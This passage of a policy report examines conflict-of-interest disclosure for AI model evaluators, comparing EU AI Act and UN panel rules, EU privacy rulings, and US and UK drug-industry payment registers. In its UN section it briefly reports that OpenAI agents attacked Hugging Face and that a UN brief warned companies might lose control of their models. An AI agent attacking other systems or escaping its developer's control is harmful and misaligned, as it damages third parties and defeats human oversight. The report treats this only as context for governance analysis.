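A reader could guess that a commercial auditor charges its clients, but could not find out who they are or what they pay. An auditor that volunteered more in its 500-word description would look more conflicted than a competitor that had the same ties and left them out.

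The lack of information also weakens the system for reporting misconduct. Journalists cannot report an auditor for holding shares they have no way of discovering. Most useful reports would have to come from the auditor's colleagues or from people at the developer, some of whom would have reasons to keep quiet.

The Government Operations Agency could fill part of this gap before the register opens. AB 1405 lists what auditors must file, so adding a field for financial interests and affiliations would probably require a new law. SB 813 gives the agency much more freedom, because the agency designs the application for independent verification organizations and must ask for enough information to judge their conflicts of interest. It could ask applicants about their main funders, corporate investors and free computing credits. But it is only required to publish the criteria, not the completed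 applications, so the public might never see the answers.

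## Expert panels of the EU and the UN, and the European rulings on privacy

California's register will list auditors but not their ties. European Union (EU) law requires one group of AI experts who advise its regulators to declare their interests publicly. Experts on a similar United Nations (UN) panel must also disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution that created the panel does not clearly give the public a right to see those disclosures.

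European law limits what can be published, partly because declarations often contain information about people other than the expert. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled against putting the names of partners and relatives online. In 2015 it had ruled in favour of revealing which experts made which comments on draft guidance.

### What the AI Act's experts must declare

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members serve renewable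 two-year terms. Their work is mostly advisory, but the Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Article 68 requires every member to draw up a declaration of interests, which must be published. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 gives the details. Under the European Union's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), a member may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during her term if that could affect her independence. "Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops AI and puts it on the market.

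This ban does not cover shares or past jobs. A researcher could leave Google, join the panel a few days later and keep her Google shares. She would probably have to declare both the job and the shares, because members must declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence. She must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members. Applicants fill in a standard template, then update it before their appointment and whenever something changes. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

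The wording about perception is useful because an expert who feels sure she is impartial must still declare a tie that would worry other people. But Article 10 sets no minimum value for shares and no look-back period for past jobs, so unless the template is more precise, two members with the same history could fill it in differently.

Another difficulty is that the Act requires publication of a declaration that must include family members. Read literally, the rules would put information about a member's husband or sister on the internet. A 2022 ruling of the Court, described below, suggests that the AI Office should publish only some of the information about family members.

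### What readers learn from a published declaration

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already publishes declarations of this sort. One from January (EFSA, 2026) lists work on conferences and studies about German and European food law. The work's impact on the person's annual earnings is given as 0 per cent, and the answer to whether the interest relates to a close family member is "No".

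A percentage of earnings shows how much someone depends on an interest without revealing their salary, much as Transluce's percentages show its dependence on developers' employees. The family question reveals that a relative has an interest without naming the relative. An AI evaluator whose husband works at a developer could answer "Yes" and name the developer.

The other declaration, which EFSA (2026) received in July, lists "No interests" under research funding, intellectual property, other memberships and other relevant interests. These entries reveal little about the person, but they show that he or she considered each heading and had nothing to enter. Most of the AI evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored had no such statement.

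Both forms show the date and time of submission, so readers can see whether a declaration is older than the work it relates to. Each person also states on the form whether they think they have a conflict of interest, but the entries above that answer are more useful to readers.

### What the EU asks of external evaluators

Evaluators hired by developers are in a different position from panel members. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for society-wide ("systemic") risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirement since August 2026.

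According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the Code promise to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. This doesn't apply if equally safe models are already available. Developers must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith, provided the evaluators handle data responsibly, don't endanger the public and don't use their findings to coerce the company. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days.

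The promise not to retaliate is stronger than anything reported in the terms of the embedding programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. It might stop a developer from cutting off a critical evaluator's account halfway through a project, but it probably wouldn't oblige the developer to choose that evaluator again. The published selection criteria are a weaker safeguard, because readers might learn from them that a developer requires independence without learning whether the evaluator it chose owns shares or whether anyone checked.

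The AI Office wants to check the qualifications and independence of external evaluators itself. On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Office had selected 20 organisations to comment, and experts from 19 took part. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its replies on 21 October, adding that its views may change as the field develops.

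A scoring system would allow for degrees of dependence, which suits a field where nearly everyone has some tie. It could give free computing credits less weight than a fee that supplies half of an evaluator's income. But the Office described its aim as communicating "(parts of) a system", and it has not promised to publish the scores. A published score would also be hard to interpret without the ties behind it, because a middling score could reflect large fees from the developer under review or small fees from several developers. The organisations invited to comment had to show experience of evaluating these models, so some of them were probably helping to design a system that would later score them.

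A third set of rules, in a draft of March 2026, would cover outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, objected that the draft did not require these experts to declare conflicts of interest, although the Commission requires panel members to do so. Under the draft, the Commission only had to take certain links into account, and these did not include research funding, access to computing power or seats on advisory boards.

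| Rules | Look-back period | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft for appointed experts | 12 months | Shared ownership, management, staff, resources or contracts |
| Uuk's proposal | 3 years | A public declaration of a wider range of ties |
| European Medicines Agency | 3 years | Employment in the drug industry, which restricts an expert's role |
| EFSA | 5 years | A declaration of investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding and more |

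Uuk's proposal is more lenient than the table suggests. Until 2 August 2028, people could go straight from a developer to evaluating models for the Commission, because so few others know how. After that date, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Ties from the two years before those 12 months would count only if they were with the developer under evaluation, and they wouldn't necessarily disqualify the expert. The proposal would also ban experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment. California dropped a similar waiting period from its law.

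Hiring people with past ties but having them declare those ties seems a sensible start. Uuk also suggests a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office, though mainly to build up the profession.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. They review the evidence for governments, which includes judging how well developers manage risk, but they do not test models. On 21 September they published a brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

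Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it had assessed. The article's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

The General Assembly expected some members to have conflicts when it wrote the panel's rules, and such an acknowledgement is not an admission of bias. A tie to a donor who invested in a developer is also less direct than a tie to the developer. The argument resembles the one about Dustin Moskovitz and METR, which the public records were too vague to settle.

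The panel's own rules would not have produced better records. The UN General Assembly (2025) requires candidates to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", whether financial, professional or personal, with their nomination, and members to keep disclosing them after their appointment. An earlier draft by the UN (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it expressly covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final version dropped those words, which would most clearly have included an indirect link through a donor.

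The disclosure paragraph does not require the UN to publish the disclosures it receives. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. In the UN's scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides on conflict of interest policies. The AI resolution did not set out a comparable process for the new panel.

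Critics had raised this problem before Byline Times did. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel's first report named its funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not include members' declarations. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues want full declarations for every member, a standing committee and rules on recusal. They disclose that one of them sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher has received Omidyar money, according to an editor's note.

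#### The case for the members

Members of the UN panel have good answers to the charge that they are not independent. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN's *FAQ* states that UN officials neither direct the panel's scientific work nor review or approve its findings. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists them publicly with short biographies, so some of the most obvious ties were never secret. When the UN announced the panel, CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reported that it included a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Under the EU's rules, both would probably have had to leave those jobs to join the AI Act's panel. The UN chose to include the private sector, so a member's job at a technology company is hardly evidence that she deceived anyone.

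Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt members' integrity, and that the missing information is not evidence that industry has captured the panel. Several of them were harsher in October, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argue that the brief on the Hugging Face attack blames the model for a failure of corporate oversight. The brief also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", discusses making companies pay for the harm they cause, and warns that a company might lose control of its models. These points count against reading the brief as lenient towards OpenAI, as someone who suspected the donors might.

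In July, the critics observed that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members, which may be a simpler explanation for it. People can sincerely hold such views without being paid to, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal them.

A shortage of qualified people is a weaker defence for the UN than for private evaluators, because more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, although far fewer of them would have known the most advanced models well. In any case, the UN could publish members' declarations without replacing anyone. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps its forms confidential but has a committee review them. Even the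 climate panel's approach would be an improvement if the UN currently has nobody reviewing the forms, though it would not let an outsider check an allegation like Ahmed's.

### The ruling against publishing relatives' names

In case C-184/20, which the Court of Justice decided in August 2022, the director of a Lithuanian environmental organisation, which received public money, objected to filing a declaration of private interests. The national ethics commission found that he had broken the law by not filing. He replied that the commission would publish the declaration on its website, violating his privacy and that of anyone he had to mention.

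The Lithuanian form covered the declarant's partner and the partner's employer, recent gifts worth more than €150, transactions worth more than €3,000 in the previous 12 months, and relatives and acquaintances who might create a conflict of interest. The commission would withhold items such as identity and social security numbers but publish most of the rest.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, but neither right is absolute. A law can restrict them if the restriction passes a test of proportionality, which has roughly four steps:

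1. The law has a legitimate aim.
2. Publication helps to achieve that aim.
3. Publication is strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work about as well.
4. The benefit to the public justifies the harm to the people concerned.

Lithuania's law passed the first two steps. The Court accepted that preventing corruption and conflicts of interest was a legitimate aim, and that publication could deter misconduct and improve public trust. The law failed on necessity. The ethics commission needed to know who the director's partner was, but the public did not. The Court thought it enough to publish a general term such as "spouse, cohabitee or partner" along with the partner's relevant interests. It took a similar view of relatives and other contacts, and found the online publication of transactions above €3,000 excessive.

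The Court held that a shortage of staff to check declarations does not entitle a state to put private information online so that the public can do the checking. This matters for a register of AI evaluators because supporters often hope that journalists and rival researchers will find what an underfunded registrar misses.

The Court also gave weight to the data being published on a website, because anyone can read it, including people with no interest in public integrity, and combine it with information from elsewhere. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data which indirectly reveals this counts as processing sensitive data, for which EU law has stricter rules.

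The Court objected mainly to identifying other people and exposing the declarant's private transactions, so the ruling still leaves room to publish a declarant's own professional interests.

### The ruling for naming experts

Case C-615/13 P, decided in July 2015, concerned comments that EFSA had sought from external experts on draft guidance. The guidance was about which scientific studies companies should submit when they apply for approval of a pesticide. Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and Pesticide Action Network Europe, requested the comments. EFSA eventually released them but removed the information showing which expert had made each one.

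EFSA had already published the experts' names, biographies and declarations of interest on its website, but the campaigners could not tell which expert had made which comment. They could see that an expert had links to industry, for example, but not whether that expert had argued for a rule that industry wanted.

A lower court sided with EFSA. On appeal, the Court of Justice agreed that the link between an expert and a comment was personal data, even though the expert had written the comment as part of a job. Under the rules at the time, the campaigners had to show that they needed the information, and EFSA had to consider whether releasing it might harm the experts' legitimate interests.

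The campaigners pointed to public accusations that EFSA used experts with links to industry, and supported the accusations with a study of one of its working groups. The Court decided that people needed the names to check each expert's impartiality in this particular task. A general appeal to transparency would not have been enough to show that need.

EFSA had argued that disclosure could damage the experts' privacy and integrity, but it offered nothing specific to these experts, so the Court annulled its refusal. A concrete threat to one of them might have led to a different result.

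The two rulings are compatible. In the Lithuanian case, the state wanted to publish relatives' names online for everyone to see, while the campaigners in the EFSA case wanted to know how named experts had carried out a public task and could explain why they needed that information. Under the EU data protection regulation that EFSA now applies to its declarations, anyone requesting personal data must still show that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest.

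### Applying the test to a register

Neither ruling concerned AI or private evaluators. They would matter most to a register run by an EU body or required by law in an EU country. A voluntary register that included people in Europe would need another legal basis, such as consent, and an evaluator cannot consent on her husband's behalf. The designers of an American register of American evaluators could mostly ignore EU law, but the same four steps would still help them decide what to publish.

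#### An evaluator's shares

Suppose a tester owns $30,000 of Anthropic shares. Publishing this would serve a legitimate aim, since the shares could affect her judgement and readers would want to know about them. It is less clear that publication is necessary. If her employer requires her to sell the shares or stand aside, a confidential declaration is enough to remove the conflict, and readers gain little from seeing it. But if she keeps the shares and goes on testing Anthropic's models, readers need to know about them to weigh her findings properly.

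The register could then publish the company's name and a value band, but not her house, savings or pension. It should probably not list every purchase and sale, given the Court's view of the Lithuanian rule on transactions. Her employer can keep that list and use it to enforce a ban on trading. The remaining harm to her privacy is modest, and she can avoid it by selling the holding.

#### A spouse's employer

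If an evaluator's husband works for the developer under evaluation, his job is relevant but his name is not. An entry such as "partner employed by OpenAI" would closely follow the Court's suggestion. "Partner" is a better word than "husband" because it doesn't reveal anyone's sexual orientation. If he teaches at a primary school, the register needs no entry for him.

He can be identified even if the register leaves out his name, because it names the tester, and anyone who knows the couple or finds a wedding photograph online can work out who he is. OpenAI, his employer, could do so more easily than most people, and he might suffer if his wife's report displeased the company. The fourth step of the test could therefore favour less detail. The register might give only "close family tie to the developer under evaluation", and publish that only if she takes part. An official would receive his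 name and job title. American disclosure rules sometimes allow part of a filing to be redacted because of a specific danger, and a register could allow the same exception here.

His past jobs should normally stay out of the register. Uuk, who wants fuller declarations than the Commission proposed, would ignore them too.

#### A past job

A tester's own past employment at a developer is the easiest of the three to justify disclosing. It is part of her professional life, and often she or her new employer has already announced it. A reader of a report on OpenAI would want to know that one of its authors used to work there, and it is hard to think of a less intrusive way to tell them. The entry needs the developer's name, the type of role and the dates, but not her salary or her reason for leaving, which could involve illness or a dispute with a manager.

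The main difficulty is deciding when to delete an entry. A job that ended six months ago is relevant to an evaluation of the same developer, but one that ended ten years ago usually isn't, unless the evaluator kept her shares. Publishing an entry becomes less necessary with time, so the register should have a fixed look-back period and delete older entries. The three years Uuk proposes would cover a long stretch of AI development and still be shorter than EFSA's period.

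In the EFSA case, the campaigners already had a public list of experts and their interests but could not answer their question from it. The same problem can arise in all three fields. A register of AI evaluators, for example, might show that a tester used to work at OpenAI but not whether she wrote the conclusions about OpenAI or only checked the references. To fill that gap, the register needs to link each declared tie to the evaluations it affects and briefly describe what the person did on each one.

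## Payments to doctors and advisers to drug regulators

Drug companies pay many of the doctors who prescribe their products, and some of the experts who advise regulators on whether to approve them. American companies have had to report their payments to doctors since 2013, so there is more than a decade of evidence on the effects of disclosure. Disclosure has generally changed behaviour less than its supporters might expect, and in some experiments advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave worse advice.

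### What Open Payments publishes

Every year, makers of drugs and medical devices in the United States report what they have given to doctors, teaching hospitals and some other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the companies file the reports, disclosure does not depend on doctors to report payments such as consulting fees.

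eCFR's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests* (2013) requires companies to report each payment to a doctor, including the doctor's name, business address and specialty, the amount and date, and any related product. The company must also assign the payment to one of 18 categories, such as royalties or food and drink, and may add an explanation.

For 2026, a company does not have to report a payment of less than $13.82 to a doctor unless its payments to that doctor exceed $138.13 over the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. The thresholds started at $10 and $100 and rise with consumer prices.

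In June 2026 CMS published 17.07 million records for 2025, covering 667,898 physicians and 1,833 companies. The records total $14.67 billion, which CMS's *Data Overview* divides into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, and $3.92 billion for everything else, including consulting, travel and meals.

Doctors have at least 45 days to check their entries before CMS publishes them. A doctor who disagrees with an entry disputes it with the company, which has a further 15 days to correct it in time for publication. If they cannot agree, CMS publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed. A dispute therefore cannot delay publication, and CMS does not have to decide who is right.

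An AI register could also collect reports from developers and let evaluators check them. Evaluators would find it harder to hide a payment if the developer had to report it too. But a developer annoyed by a critical report might overstate its support, for example by valuing free computing credits at full retail price. If the two sides disagree about an amount, the register should publish both figures.

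#### Relatives and shares

Under Open Payments, if a doctor's relative owns part of a drug company, the company reports the stake under the doctor's name and indicates that an immediate family member holds it, but need not name the relative. The European Court similarly suggested a general term such as "partner", though the American rule also covers siblings, grandparents and in-laws. The American rule would therefore include the adult sister in Bak-Coleman's example, whose shares the specific questions in AEF-1 would not cover.

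The rule on shares would suit AI evaluators less well. Companies do not report doctors' holdings of publicly traded shares, or stock options that a doctor received as pay and has not yet exercised. One doctor's prescriptions will hardly affect a large drug company's share price, but an evaluator's report on a dangerous model might affect the share price of its developer. If an AI register copied these exceptions, it would omit shares in any publicly traded developer and many former employees' unexercised options.

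#### Enforcement

A company that fails to report a payment faces a fine of up to $10,000, or up to $100,000 if it did so knowingly. Its fines cannot exceed $1.15 million a year in total, before adjustment for inflation. CMS imposed no fines in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026). It sent nine warning letters and completed four audits, three of which found minor problems or none. Its contacts with companies also led to 2,170 records being corrected or updated.

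These figures could reflect good compliance or light checking, and four audits among roughly 1,800 companies are too few to tell which. A registrar for a few dozen AI evaluators could check every entry.

### Delayed publication of research payments

A payment record can reveal what a company is developing, because entries for research usually name the study and the product. Companies can therefore ask CMS to delay publication of payments for research on new products or new uses of existing ones.

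The company still reports the payment to CMS on the usual schedule, but marks it for delay. CMS keeps the record confidential, even if someone files a freedom of information request. It publishes the payment in the first annual release after the FDA approves the product or four years have passed since the payment, whichever comes first. Each year the company must confirm that approval is still pending. If the company doesn't mark the record for delay, CMS publishes it with the others.

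The same problem can arise when a developer pays someone to test an unreleased model, since the payment might reveal that the model exists or what it can do. An AI register could adopt a similar delay, with the model's release in place of FDA approval. Four years would be far too long, because readers need to know about the payment when they read the evaluation. The delay should end when the evaluator publishes its findings or the developer releases the model. The register would also need a fixed limit, perhaps a few months, for models that are never released.

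Under the American rule, CMS does not publish payment records for which a delay has been requested (*Open Payments Program Year 2025*, 2026). A patient who looks up her doctor will see only the other payments and may reasonably assume that the list is complete. CMS could easily correct that impression, without naming the product, by noting on the doctor's entry that one payment is delayed.

The British government considered requiring something similar. In 2023 it proposed letting companies withhold commercially sensitive payments if they published their reasons and declared that they had used the exemption. Of the 593 people and organisations that answered the question, 76 agreed and 410 wanted no exemption, according to the UK government's *Government response* (2025). Most respondents were members of the public who chose to take part, so the result is a poor guide to general opinion. Organisations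 were much more divided: 21 of 76 opposed any exemption and 20 favoured publishing a redacted version.

### Disclosure UK and the right to refuse

Britain has no equivalent law. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade group, runs a database called Disclosure UK. ABPI members and other companies that follow the ABPI's code must report to it. *Disclosure UK 2025*, by Aggarwal and Fell, counts 150 companies and £929.6 million of payments and benefits in kind for that year. Aggarwal works for the ABPI, and Fell heads the body that regulates the industry's code.

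From the start, many companies asked doctors and other health professionals for consent before naming them. If someone refused, the company included their payments in an anonymous total. The share of professionals named has risen considerably since then.

| Year of payments | Estimated share of professionals named |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 55% |
| 2021 | 72.6% |
| 2022 | 78.8% |
| 2023 | 80.8% |
| 2024 | 91.9% |
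| 2025 | 93.6% |

The 2015 figure comes from ABPI, and the 2021 and 2022 figures come from *More healthcare professionals named on database listing payments from industry* (Wise, 2024). All six figures are estimates, because a doctor who works with several companies may be counted anonymously in more than one total. ABPI uses a formula to allow for this.

#### How refusals affect the data

Refusals to be named make even the named entries hard to trust. Suppose one company names a doctor it paid £300 for a talk, while another includes her £8,000 consulting fee in its anonymous total. A reader who looked her up would find only the £300 and probably conclude that her ties to industry were trivial.

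In 2025, named professionals made up 93.6 per cent of the professionals who received non-research payments, and they received 95.1 per cent of the money. Those who were not named therefore received slightly less on average. These totals do not suggest that the best-paid doctors are the most likely to refuse to be named, although a few of the unnamed could still have received large payments.

The rising percentages also exclude research and development payments, which make up 70 per cent of the value in Disclosure UK and which companies publish only as totals. Aggarwal and Fell attribute this partly to confidentiality agreements and the need to keep some studies blinded, and add that European industry rules require only totals. Open Payments, by contrast, eventually publishes the delayed payments individually.

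#### The move away from consent

The share of professionals named rose by 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Aggarwal and Fell attribute the improvement since 2015 to long campaigning by professional bodies and to a change in how companies apply data protection law. A growing number of companies rely on "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. This legal basis lets them publish personal data if their reasons outweigh the person's interests, and more than 60 companies used it for the 2025 data. Doctors can still object, and some may have good reasons to.

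A register that published AI evaluators' interests only with their consent would probably begin with similar gaps, and they would matter more. If two evaluators in a team of six refused, the missing entries could include the only conflict on the project. The British experience suggests that, where the law allows, the registrar should publish relevant ties by default and consider individual objections. The registrar should also state how many objections it has accepted.

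In December 2025 the government decided to write guidance for companies instead of a disclosure law, even though 91.6 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported a duty to publish. It argued that guidance would help patients sooner and spare small businesses from regulation, but kept the option of legislating later. The guidance was still in preparation in June 2026, when the Patient Safety Commissioner said she looked forward to working on it.

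### Waivers for FDA advisers

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a new drug, it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that members must disclose their financial conflicts to the agency. The full declaration stays confidential, like the forms many American officials file. A member with a disqualifying interest cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver.

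*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes two tests for a conflict-of-interest waiver: whether the interest is too small to be likely to affect the expert's integrity, and whether the FDA's need for the expert outweighs the conflict. Officials consider the kind of interest, its value and whether it belongs to the expert or someone else.

When the FDA grants a waiver to a committee member with a financial conflict of interest, federal law requires it to publish the type, nature and size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver, normally before the meeting. A reader might learn that a member owns shares in a competitor and that the FDA could not find anyone else with the same expertise. Readers do not learn about the member's other finances, experts whom the FDA excluded, or interests that it considered harmless.

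This is a sensible model for AI evaluation because it publishes only the ties that matter to a particular task and explains why the conflicted person is taking part. Under it, someone would have had to justify keeping METR's evaluator on the project during job talks with Anthropic. The field has so few experts that the justification might often be good.

The FDA can choose its advisers and turn them away, but AI evaluators have no comparable authority above them. If an evaluator granted conflict-of-interest waivers to its own staff, it would be judging whether it could do without people it had already hired. Letting a developer grant the waivers would be worse, since it could refuse them to its critics.

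The waiver system also covers some participants better than others. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies. At a hearing on a drug made by Sprout Pharmaceuticals, many of the public speakers who urged approval had received money from Sprout, such as for travel, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug. An AI register that covered only individuals' own finances would similarly miss an evaluator whose salary depends on a developer's donation to her employer.

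### Advisers with one tie and advisers with several

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared advisers' declared interests with their votes. It covered almost 1,400 committee members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On average, 13 per cent of the participants had a financial interest in a company whose product was under review, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog.

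Advisers to drug regulators were more likely to vote in favour of a drug's maker if it was the only company they had financial ties to. Those who also had ties to other companies showed no such bias.

The difference may arise because an expert who consults for five companies depends less on each one, and may not want to help one client at the expense of another. Companies may also hire different kinds of people for exclusive and non-exclusive work. An expert who already liked a company's drugs might also be more willing to work for it. Pham-Kanter observed votes and did not assign the ties at random, so the study can't separate these explanations.

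A few months later, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on a second study, which concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on the outcomes of votes. Both findings can be true, because one or two committee members who lean towards a company will rarely change the result unless the others are almost evenly split.

An AI evaluation may offer less of this protection, because a team of six usually produces one report and a lead author with a conflict could influence all of it. The finding about exclusive ties seems more likely to apply to AI evaluators, since one that gets most of its work from a single developer faces the same pressure. This is a reason for a register to show all of an evaluator's ties to developers together, with the approximate share of its income from each. If the register showed only the tie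 to the company under review, an evaluator with five clients could look as dependent as an evaluator with one.

But an AI evaluator with ties to several developers could still be biased towards the industry as a whole. Two developers that compete for customers may both benefit if the public thinks advanced models are safe. An evaluator that relies on both has little reason to favour either, but it might hesitate to conclude that the whole industry should slow down.

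### Prescribing and payments after disclosure

Open Payments might lead doctors to refuse payments that would embarrass them, or to accept the money and take more care over what they prescribe. Studies have found some evidence of both, but the effects are small or inconsistent.

Massachusetts adopted its own disclosure law before the federal one. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research that found that prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell there. Prescriptions for both branded and generic versions fell, so doctors were not just switching patients to generics.

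Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, studied the extension of Open Payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2021. Doctors had been covered since 2013. The study used records for about 1.25 million clinicians to compare how the two groups' prescribing changed from 2016 to 2022. If disclosure reduced the influence of drug companies, the newly covered group should have moved towards generics faster than the doctors did.

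The share of prescriptions written for generics rose by only 0.23 percentage points, or about one extra generic in every 430 prescriptions. Nadeem and colleagues call this increase "likely clinically insignificant". They also acknowledge that the two groups were already on slightly different trends, which they adjusted for, and that the change took place during the pandemic.

This result depends heavily on features of medicine. About 85 per cent of the newly covered group's prescriptions were already generic, and other policies encouraged generics, so disclosure could change little. Those who received payments got about $500 a year on average, whereas an AI evaluator's shares or job offer could be worth a thousand times as much. No one could repeat the study with evaluators, because they produce only a few dozen reports a year and their work has no equivalent of the generic drug to measure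 bias against.

Research on the payments themselves is more relevant. One study in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that the federal law hardly changed average payments but led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Another found that in states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors with minor ties decided that a free meal was not worth being listed publicly, while those with large contracts had little reason to give them up.

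*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found, by contrast, that after the federal disclosure law, surgeons received more payments, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. Research payments did not change noticeably. The researchers had data from before the law because a 2007 legal settlement had already forced makers of hip and knee implants to publish their payments to surgeons.

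The studies differ on whether payments became larger or smaller, but they suggest that companies and doctors may change the form of their relationships when payments are published. AI developers and evaluators could do the same. If a register listed fees but not computing credits, developers would have a reason to pay evaluators in credits. A rule that covers everything of value, as the American one largely does, is harder to avoid.

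### Advisers who disclose a conflict

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was high. The experimenters disclosed this conflict to only some of the people guessing.

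Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about it. Those people did not discount the advice enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off than secrecy.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) offers and tests two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the listener to discount their advice, so they exaggerate it to compensate.

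FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2011 study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. As in the original study, Sah found that disclosure made advisers more biased, this time about house prices. But she found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, who were not clearly less accurate. It is therefore less certain that disclosure harms recipients than that it makes advisers more biased.

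Other experiments have found that disclosure can improve advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their profession put clients first, because it reminded them of that norm, but increased bias when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Cain and Banker are sceptical of the favourable results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a consulting contract may sincerely believe in the company's drug.

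AI evaluators have more reason to be careful than someone advising a stranger about a jar of coins, because colleagues review their work and other evaluators may later test the same model. Strategic exaggeration would also be difficult in a capability test with a published method and score, but easier in a review based on private documents. Moral licensing may be a risk in either case, since someone who has carefully listed her shares could feel that she has done her duty and need not worry about them.

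Another difference favours disclosure. The advisers in the coin experiment could not turn down the conflict, but an evaluator can often sell her shares or postpone job talks. Having to publish her interests gives her a reason to do so, because people are more likely to trust a report whose authors can truthfully declare none. The main benefit of a register might be that evaluators give up ties before they have to declare them.

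### What readers do with a disclosure

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with readers who knew the subject well. Between 2014 and 2018, a medical journal randomly chose which of its reviewers would see authors' conflict of interest declarations. The trial included 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts.

Authors' declarations about conflicts of interest had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations, even when they reported conflicts. The declarations also didn't affect seven other ratings, including those for methods, conclusions and objectivity, according to Maderer (2019), in *Study*. Reviewers may have thought the conflicts were unimportant, or may not have known how much to adjust for them.

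This trial is probably the closest of these studies to AI evaluation, because expert reviewers judged written work by people they usually had no personal relationship with. It suggests that readers may not correct for a conflict of interest even when they know about it. But the reviewers could examine the methods and data. Readers of a heavily redacted report on an AI developer have much less evidence, so they may give more weight to the authors' ties, though not necessarily the right amount.

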